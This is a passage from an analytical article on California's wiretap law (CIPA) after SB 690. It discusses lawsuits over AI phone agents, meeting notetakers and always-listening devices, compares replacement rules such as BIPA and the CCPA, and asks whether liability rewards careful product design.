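In his signing message, Newsom described small businesses that "unwittingly" installed tracking software. But the law has no size limit, and its critics focus on the protection it also gives national retailers and technology companies. CalMatters reports that Meta was among the bill's most active supporters, alongside Amazon, Google and X. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, which the lawyer and lobbyist Andrew Kingman created in 2024, spent more than $234,000 on the bill in two quarters of 2026. Kingman is also general counsel of an industry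 coalition that Amazon, Meta and Google support.

Matt Schwartz of Consumer Reports told CalMatters that large companies use smaller organisations "as the mouthpiece" because their own brands may be too toxic. Kingman declined to comment on the record about this. The lobbying explains why the law protects companies of every size, but it does not make complaints like Loffgren's less genuine.

Advocacy groups disagreed about the final version. Ultraviolet, a women's advocacy group, opposed the original bill for fear that it would undo the Flo verdict against Meta, but dropped its opposition after Caballero narrowed the bill. The verdict should stand because it rests on section 632. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still opposed the bill. Its director of state affairs, Hayley Tsukayama, told Johnson that the bill "never should have been signed".

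The committee's staff thought individuals would lose little from the change, because they could still sue over secret surveillance under other laws. That is true of someone whose phone call a company recorded, but less true of someone whose location a data broker collected through an app, as Kochava allegedly did, because courts have held that location is not the contents of a communication under section 631. That person may now have to rely on a public authority. The Federal Trade Commission settled a case with Kochava in May 2026, but California's attorney general has never enforced CIPA against online activity, as the Alliance for Legal Fairness told the Assembly committee.

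### Where the lawsuits may go next

Because SB 690 leaves sections 631, 632 and 632.7 alone, the suits against ConverseNow, Google, Otter, Granola and Sharp HealthCare continue under the same rules. Plaintiffs' lawyers are already replacing pen register claims with claims under section 631, the federal Wiretap Act and fraud law (Pan, Kiefer and Landis, 2026, *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*). In November a federal judge let a state wiretapping claim proceed against a laser hair removal chain accused of sharing health information with Google, because the customer had plausibly alleged that someone read her communications in transit (Law360, *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit*).

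Some of these lawyers may start suing over AI phone agents. Section 632.7 applies even if no outsider listens in and the conversation isn't confidential, so a claim that a business recorded a mobile call without announcing it is almost as easy to plead as a pen register claim. A lawyer could look for defendants by calling businesses and checking whether they announce the recording, although people who call hoping to be recorded may have trouble arguing that they didn't consent.

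Newsom wants the Legislature to go further in 2027. He wrote in his message that other old parts of the law are "susceptible to abuse by overly aggressive litigants". He didn't name them, but Pan and colleagues think he meant section 631, which the coalition that lobbied for SB 690 has said it will try to change. Judge Chhabria would prefer legislators to start again.

### The replacements on offer

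Several existing laws could serve as models. They differ in who has to act, who can enforce them and what a breach costs.

| Rule | Who has to act | Who enforces it | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPA sections 631, 632 and 632.7 | Whoever listens or records must get everyone's consent | The people affected, and prosecutors | $5,000 per violation |
| CIPA section 638.51 on websites, from 2027 | The site's owner must get consent | The attorney general | $5,000 per violation |
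| California Consumer Privacy Act | The consumer must opt out | The attorney general and a state privacy agency | Fines of about $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
| BIPA (Illinois) | The company must get a written release | Anyone whose body or voice it measures | $1,000 or $5,000 per person |
| Texas biometric law | The company must give notice and get consent | The attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |
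| Illinois law on AI in therapy | The therapist must get written consent | A state licensing department | Up to $10,000 per violation |

Business groups want the Consumer Privacy Act to replace CIPA online. Alastair Mactaggart, who sponsored the Act, has argued that asking for consent offers a false choice because most people would just click "I agree". That argument has force for websites but works badly for sound. Someone who phones Domino's has nothing to click, and ConverseNow already has the recording by the time the caller learns that the company exists.

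The Act also covers only companies that earn more than about $25 million a year, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or make half their revenue from selling personal data, so it usually would not cover a plumber who secretly recorded customers. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, adds that telling a shop to stop sharing data does not necessarily stop a software company whose tracker is already on the shop's website.

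People can generally sue under the Act only over poor security, although some judges have let tracking claims proceed on that basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Act Sparks Website Tracking Technology Suits*. California will also require browsers to offer a setting that tells every covered website not to sell or share the user's data. That could make opting out online much easier, but nothing comparable exists for phone calls or meetings.

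Leaving enforcement to the attorney general ends speculative demand letters, because a public official gains nothing from a $10,000 settlement with a small business. It can also produce very large payments. Texas obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 over face recognition, and $1.375 billion from Google in 2025 over claims that included voiceprints. Each was far larger than any of the class settlements over Siri, Google Assistant or Flo.

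The weakness is that enforcement depends on one office's priorities and budget. According to CalMatters, an analysis for the Assembly's public safety committee warned that California's attorney general lacks the staff to police every website. Secret recordings would be even harder to police, because investigators can inspect a website's code remotely but can't see what a vendor does with a phone call.

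Illinois had a similar problem with runaway damages and solved it differently. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), a worker sued the hamburger chain for making staff scan their fingerprints. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a company breaks BIPA with every scan, not just the first. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers, and the court suggested that legislators revisit the law. In 2024, legislators amended it to rule out a separate payment for each scan.

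California ended private lawsuits under one section of CIPA but kept damages at $5,000 per violation. Illinois still allows private lawsuits under BIPA but now counts damages per person instead of per violation. The Illinois approach would suit call recording better, since callers are often the only people with a reason to complain. For the restaurant chain that recorded 100,000 calls from 40,000 people, it would cut the maximum damages under CIPA from $500 million to $200 million. If California also adopted BIPA's $1,000 rate for negligence, the maximum would fall to $40 million.

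BIPA's requirement of a written release is harder to copy. An employer can easily get one from its staff, and a notetaker could ask each guest to accept before joining a meeting, but a person wearing smart glasses on a train can't collect signatures from the other passengers.

**Rules for particular settings.** Illinois also passed one of the first laws to address AI recording directly, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025. A therapist who wants to use AI to record or transcribe a session must tell the patient so in writing, explain why, and get the patient's written consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. A similar rule for all clinics would have settled much of the dispute over Sharp HealthCare's AI scribes, in which patients say their charts falsely state that they consented. Since January 2026, Texas has required health providers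 to tell patients about some uses of AI, but its law does not require them to get patients' permission.

Rules like these are easier to write because legislators know who will be in the room and who can ask for consent. They do not help with a phone agent or a pendant that hears whoever is nearby, so California would still need a general rule.

If legislators rewrite section 631 in 2027, lowering damages would reduce what companies pay for mistakes but would not clarify what the law requires. A vendor would still not know whether a contract that forbids training makes it a tool rather than an eavesdropper, whether software can "read" a message, or whether copying a conversation to analyse later counts as reading it in transit. Judges have disagreed about the first and third questions for years, and legislators could answer all three in a few sentences.

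## Do these lawsuits reward careful design or punish at random?

Any rewrite of section 631 would replace a law that already creates incentives for how companies design their software. Liability creates coherent incentives if companies owe more when they do more harm, can learn the rule before they switch the software on, and can lower their risk with precautions they can afford.

If a company could owe the same $5,000 for overhearing a pizza order as for overhearing a therapy session, it has no legal reason to guard the therapy session more closely. A company that can't learn the rule in advance will treat lawsuits as bad luck and set money aside instead of changing its product. If no precaution reduces its liability, a company can only pay or withdraw the product, which is a good result if the product does more harm than good and a bad one otherwise.

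Harm is hard to measure when nobody knows who heard a recording. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of SB 690 that injuries such as identity theft and reputational damage often come long after the violation, so requiring proof of them would seriously weaken the law. Exposure is a fairer measure, and it depends on how sensitive the words were, how many people or companies obtained them, how long they kept them and what they did with them.

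By that measure, current rulings give better incentives for some choices than for others:

| Choice | Does liability follow harm? | Can a business know the rule in advance? | Is there a cheap precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing in-house or through a vendor | Weakly | Mostly | For large businesses |
| A contract that forbids training or allows it | Under the extension test | No, it depends on the judge | Yes |
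| A visible notetaker or a hidden one | Not clearly so far | Not yet | Yes, a default setting |
| A general notice or one naming the vendor | Only if callers act on it | Partly | Yes, a few seconds of audio |
| California state court or a federal court elsewhere | No | The state's rule, but not the court | No |

### Transcribing calls in-house or through a vendor

Suppose two clinics transcribe patients' calls live with the same software. One runs it on its own server and the other pays a vendor to run it. The first clinic is not liable under section 631, because a party cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation. The second clinic's vendor can face a claim for eavesdropping, and the clinic can face a claim for aiding it. Privacy World's *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) infers this risk to customers from the ConverseNow ruling. Judges have drawn a similar line in pen register cases. In January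 2026 one held that Apple's own apps were part of the source of a communication, and so were not devices that recorded it. Sections 632 and 632.7, which cover recording, treat the two clinics alike.

Using a vendor exposes patients somewhat more, because another company holds their words, and a vendor with hundreds of clients can combine calls in ways a single clinic could not. But a specialist may also protect recordings better than a small clinic that keeps them on its own server. A company the size of Google can transcribe calls to its own help line, add them to the data it already has about the callers, and remain a party to the calls. Section 631 liability therefore depends more on how many companies are involved than on what they do with callers' words.

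### A contract that forbids training or allows it

Training on calls exposes callers more than transcribing them does, because the vendor keeps the words for longer and its staff may listen to some of them, but the increase may be modest. Judge Jenkins of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois called RingCentral's use of calls to improve its products "entirely internal" when she considered whether Megan Lisota's injury resembled the publicising of private facts. She saw no allegation that the information might reach the public, and contrasted RingCentral with companies that collect data through tracking pixels to sell advertising.

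Under the extension test, a vendor that gives up AI training lowers its risk, as it would under a coherent rule. Under the capability test as Judge Lin applied it to Google, a contractual ban may not lower the risk at all. That result is less arbitrary than it looks, because a promise in a contract is easier to change than a system that blocks the vendor's access. In *Khan v. Figma*, one of the suits that Farley and Saladrigas list, the plaintiffs allege that the design-software company changed its terms and then opted its customers into AI training by default. A judge who gives credit only for technical barriers is asking for a stronger but more expensive safeguard.

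A vendor can't tell which safeguard it needs until it knows which judge will hear its case. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Gutierrez* that being able to read messages is not enough for liability came only at summary judgment. Jones Walker thinks such rulings limit liability at the margins without settling the question about vendors. A vendor that did nothing with its customers' calls may therefore have to pay for years of litigation before that fact helps its defense.

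### A visible notetaker or a hidden one

A notetaker that joins a meeting under its own name gives people a chance to object, hold something back or leave. A tool that runs unseen on one participant's laptop does not, even if it sends the same words to the same kind of company. The visible notetaker therefore does less harm and should carry less legal risk.

So far, the lawsuits haven't clearly rewarded careful design. Otter's bot is visible, and Otter still failed to get the main wiretap claims dismissed. No judge has ruled on Granola's hidden tool. Before the Otter decision, Barnes & Thornburg argued that a win for Otter would not necessarily protect Granola, because hiding the tool is central to what Granola sells. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the complaint quotes this line from Granola's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." A jury would probably hold that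 line against Granola on the question of consent.

The hidden design could still fare better on the question of whether the vendor is an outsider, since it looks more like Ulrich's tape recorder. A cynical vendor might decide to keep its tool hidden and stop advertising that it is. Turning on the notices Granola already offers would protect people better and take almost no effort.

### A general notice or one that names the vendor

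After *Busby*, a business cannot rely on "this call will be recorded" to cover live analysis by a company the caller has never heard of. Telling callers the vendor's name and purpose is probably the cheapest precaution.

Whether naming the vendor reduces harm depends on what callers do with the information. A patient with a toothache who hears the name Invoca is unlikely to hang up and look for another dentist. The recording then still goes to the same place, and the longer notice has mainly moved the risk from the business to the patient. Telling the patient that the vendor may train its products on the call would be more informative than naming the vendor.

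Website owners can sometimes show consent with just a privacy policy. In the suit over Meta's tracking on food banks' websites, the court accepted Meta's policies as proof of consent. Inside Class Actions' *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026) advises defendants that arguments from privacy policies can still end a case at the first stage. It seems odd that a policy few visitors read can defeat a claim when a recorded message that every caller hears may not.

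### California state court or a federal court elsewhere

Lisota lost her case for good in Chicago, but a Californian could bring a claim over the same words reaching the same company. Suppose a Californian called a clinic in Fresno on a mobile phone, and RingCentral recorded and transcribed the call without saying so. In a California state court, the caller could claim $5,000 under section 632.7 without showing that the call was confidential or that RingCentral was an outsider. RingCentral might escape liability if it counted as a telephone company, but the clinic would not.

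States may protect their residents more than Congress does, and a business can learn California's rule before it takes a call. It is harder to justify different outcomes for people who sue under the same California statute in different courts, which can happen because only federal judges require a concrete injury. Coblentz, a law firm that tracks these rulings, lists a February 2026 case in which a federal judge held that searches for allegedly sensitive health terms on a public website were not private enough to meet that requirement.

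Standing is one of the few points in a wiretap suit where judges consider how sensitive the information was. But it is a crude test, because depending on the ruling, the plaintiff can claim either the full $5,000 or nothing.

In her student article *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, Aiello argues that the standing rule in *Popa* will eventually conflict with the capability test, because federal courts cannot enforce the test if capability alone is not an injury. The dismissal of the Gemini suit in July 2026 supports her argument.

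The conflict is smaller for phone calls and meetings. In those cases, judges have accepted secret listening as a sufficient injury, and they use the capability test only to decide whether the listener was an outsider. *Popa* may also move many other claims to state court without ending them.

### What the old laws do well

California's 1967 wiretap law is worded generally enough to cover products that nobody had imagined when it was written. Eliza Taylor could therefore sue over an AI phone agent without waiting for legislators to pass a law on them. Illinois's newer law on AI in therapy covers only that setting. Robert Tauler, who represents plaintiffs, said in Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Suits Under California Wiretap Law Stand on Shaky Ground* (2026) that it would be strange to decide that "the law applied only to technologies that no longer exist".

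Faranesh (2025) argues in *Tapping Out of the Wiretap* that judges misread the Legislature's intent when they apply CIPA so broadly that ordinary web tools count as covert surveillance, and that the resulting liability could cripple online businesses. She would have courts ask instead whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, a standard they already use to decide when the police need a warrant. She says this would fit CIPA's original concern with unlawful wiretapping by law enforcement.

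Her history seems too narrow, because CIPA lets people sue private eavesdroppers, and its leading early cases, *Rogers* and *Ribas*, concerned private phone calls. Her test is more convincing. Section 632 already works much like it, and the Assembly committee found that plaintiffs bring far fewer cases under that section. Judges generally presume that online messages are not confidential, but they have made exceptions where the company promised privacy, as Google did for private browsing and Flo did for its users' health data.

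Applied to section 631, such a test would probably end many suits over web analytics and keep those over secret listening to calls. But a company that promised nothing would be safer than one that broke a promise, so lawyers might advise their clients to promise less. The protection would also weaken as recording became common, as with section 632.

CIPA also makes a company ask before it records, which suits speech better than the Consumer Privacy Act's right to object afterwards.

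CIPA also lets people sue without waiting for a regulator to act, and without private suits the public might know much less about how Otter or ConverseNow handles conversations. Researchers can also measure practices against the statute. *Every Keystroke You Make (2025)*, a study of scripts that capture what people type on websites, used CIPA for its legal analysis because the statute has a stricter consent rule and more case law on web tracking.

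Private enforcers, however, choose whom to sue based on how much the defendant is likely to pay, and it isn't clear that the plumbing companies sued around Sacramento were the worst threat to privacy in California.

### What they do badly

The most common complaint is that courts apply different tests. John Jackson, a lawyer who advises companies, told Bloomberg Government that the law was "still such a minefield" and that the lack of consensus puts enormous pressure on defendants to settle smaller cases. Federal claims are no more predictable, because courts were still divided over the crime-tort exception in 2025, according to WilmerHale's *2025 Year in Review* (2026).

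Plaintiffs have a good reply about phone calls. A business that announces the recording, names the vendor, says what the vendor will do with the call and bars the vendor from using it for training has a strong defence under any of the tests. The uncertainty is about how much less would be enough, and the burden of being careful is small.

This reply works better for a bank than for a plumber. A small business usually buys its phone software on standard terms, so it can't negotiate what the vendor does with the calls, and it can't easily do the work in-house. Section 631's penalty on outsourcing therefore falls hardest on the businesses least able to avoid it. The vendor could solve the problem for all its customers by running the software so that its own staff and models can't reach the recordings. Liability would push vendors to do this if judges consistently gave them credit for it.

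A fixed sum of $5,000 makes sense because few people could prove how much a secret recording harmed them. But the sum doesn't have to be the same for every recording, and BIPA already sets different sums for careless and reckless companies. Settlements don't restore the link between payment and harm, because the amount depends on the size of the class and the strength of the procedural defences as well as on what the company overheard.

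The Alliance for Legal Fairness cites an analysis of 64 healthcare-related class actions under CIPA. Lawyers' fees averaged more than $2 million per case, while class members recovered an average of $17.67 each. These lobby group figures are better evidence that the suits compensate people badly than that they fail to deter, because a company deciding whether to record its patients cares about the total it might pay, whoever receives it.

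Consent may offer little protection if people give it without thinking. Ashkan Soltani, who helped design the Consumer Privacy Act, called this "opt-in fatigue", meaning that people agree to whatever gets them the service. The Assembly's public safety committee offered a partial answer in its analysis. It contrasted the usual wording about "marketing cookies" with a notice stating that Oracle tracks visitors' information for sale, possibly to law enforcement, and thought the blunter version would get much more attention. That may be right for a company people have heard of and a use they would dislike, but it seems less likely for the tenth such notice in a day.

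Lawsuits can also discourage vendors from being open about their products. Farley and Saladrigas report that plaintiffs' lawyers search vendors' marketing for statements about training and transcription, and use published customer lists as a "short list" of future defendants. A vendor can respond by changing what its product does, but saying less about it is easier.

### What companies have changed

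Security cameras, an older technology, offer some evidence that eavesdropping law can shape a product. According to Dickinson Wright's *When the Microphone Lives on Your Face*, most of them record only video because adding sound would make the wiretap laws apply. This is a law firm's observation, not a count, but it is plausible because the rule is easy to know and leaving out a microphone costs very little.

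There is less evidence that lawsuits have led to more careful design in AI products and their predecessors. Yahoo's settlement changed when the company scanned emails but let the scanning continue. Apple and Google were responding to news reports as well as lawsuits when they made human review opt-in. Amazon withdrew a privacy setting on some Echo models while the Alexa suit was still pending. According to the complaint against Granola, its notices were still off by default almost a year after the first suit against Otter.

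Customers have reacted more visibly than vendors. Corporate lawyers have begun removing AI notetakers from meetings, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). They worry mainly that an opponent in a lawsuit can demand the transcript, including jokes and hasty remarks. Letting an outside company's bot hear legal advice may also forfeit the confidentiality that normally protects that advice. Removing the bots also protects guests' privacy, but the lawyers are doing it to protect their own clients' secrets.

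UC Today reports that the University of Washington, Chapman University and the University of California, Riverside have banned Read AI from their Zoom and Teams systems. No court ordered the bans, and the universities may have been as concerned about data security as about recording laws. Such bans don't seem to have slowed adoption much. In a 2025 survey of IT and business leaders by Fellow.ai, which sells an AI notetaker, three out of four professionals were using one at work.

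Law firms give the most advice about contracts. Shayna Goldblatt Proler and Tyler Young warn in *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that giving a vendor rights to mine meeting data can make the customer liable for the vendor's violations. They suggest limiting those rights and asking each participant to consent at the start, with a procedure for people who join late. MoFo advises makers of notetakers to give clear notice of the tool. It is unknown how many companies follow this advice, and no major vendor appears to have announced that it stopped training on conversations because of a wiretap suit.

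Insurers could do a lot to encourage careful design by charging less to businesses that announce recordings or bar their use in AI training, or by refusing to cover those that don't. They have not yet done this on any visible scale. *AI Chatbots Spark Coverage Concerns Over Privacy Claims* (Mandato, 2025) reports only that the suits have raised doubts about whether general liability and cyber policies cover them. A business that assumes, perhaps wrongly, that its policy will pay has less reason to be careful.

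### Agents that listen all the time

A phone agent or notetaker can announce that it is listening because somebody knows who is taking part, but a device that takes in its surroundings all day picks up people whom nobody could have warned. Tech Brew, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a growing number of people who record every social interaction with apps, clip-on microphones and smart jewellery, many apparently without asking permission.

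*Overhearing LLM Agents (2025)*, a survey of AI systems that listen to human conversations and offer suggestions, cites earlier research in which fewer than half of the people questioned said they would be comfortable with an always-listening device. It recommends mechanisms that tell everyone when a system is recording. Notifying people is easier than asking for their consent, but the notice would have the same legal limits as the light on Meta's glasses.

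Some precautions considerably lower the legal risk of such a device. Processing sound on the device, without sending any to the maker, lowers the maker's risk but not the wearer's. Asking aloud for consent at the start of a meal or meeting, or building the device without a microphone, lowers the risk for both.

Quick deletion helps a company much less. Liability under CIPA arises when somebody records the words or learns their meaning, so a company that deletes bystanders' speech after ten seconds could owe as much per violation as one that keeps it for ten years. Keeping the speech for years puts bystanders at far greater risk, and a legislator who wanted to reward careful design could start by making damages reflect that difference.

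The most promising design captures only the owner's speech, as in CONCORD, an always-on assistant described in *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Basu and Ranganathan, 2026). When Bob talks to Alice, his assistant hears only his half of the conversation and may miss, for instance, where they agreed to meet. It can then ask Alice's assistant, which shares the detail only if her permissions allow it.

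This comes close to what all-party consent requires, because Bob's assistant receives what Alice said only if she agrees. But if Alice doesn't have a compatible assistant, Bob's has to infer what she said or work without it. The device also has to distinguish Bob's voice from everyone else's, which could make BIPA apply.

If an agent has to understand what other people say in places where they reasonably expect privacy and have no chance to respond, no precaution short of switching it off is enough. The clearest example is the receptionist whom Ruth's glasses overhear in the waiting room. A light or an announcement might warn the patient at the desk, but the patient still has to discuss the prescription. The maker can withdraw the feature or accept the risk of being sued. That risk may be small, because the people with the best claims will rarely find out that anyone recorded them.
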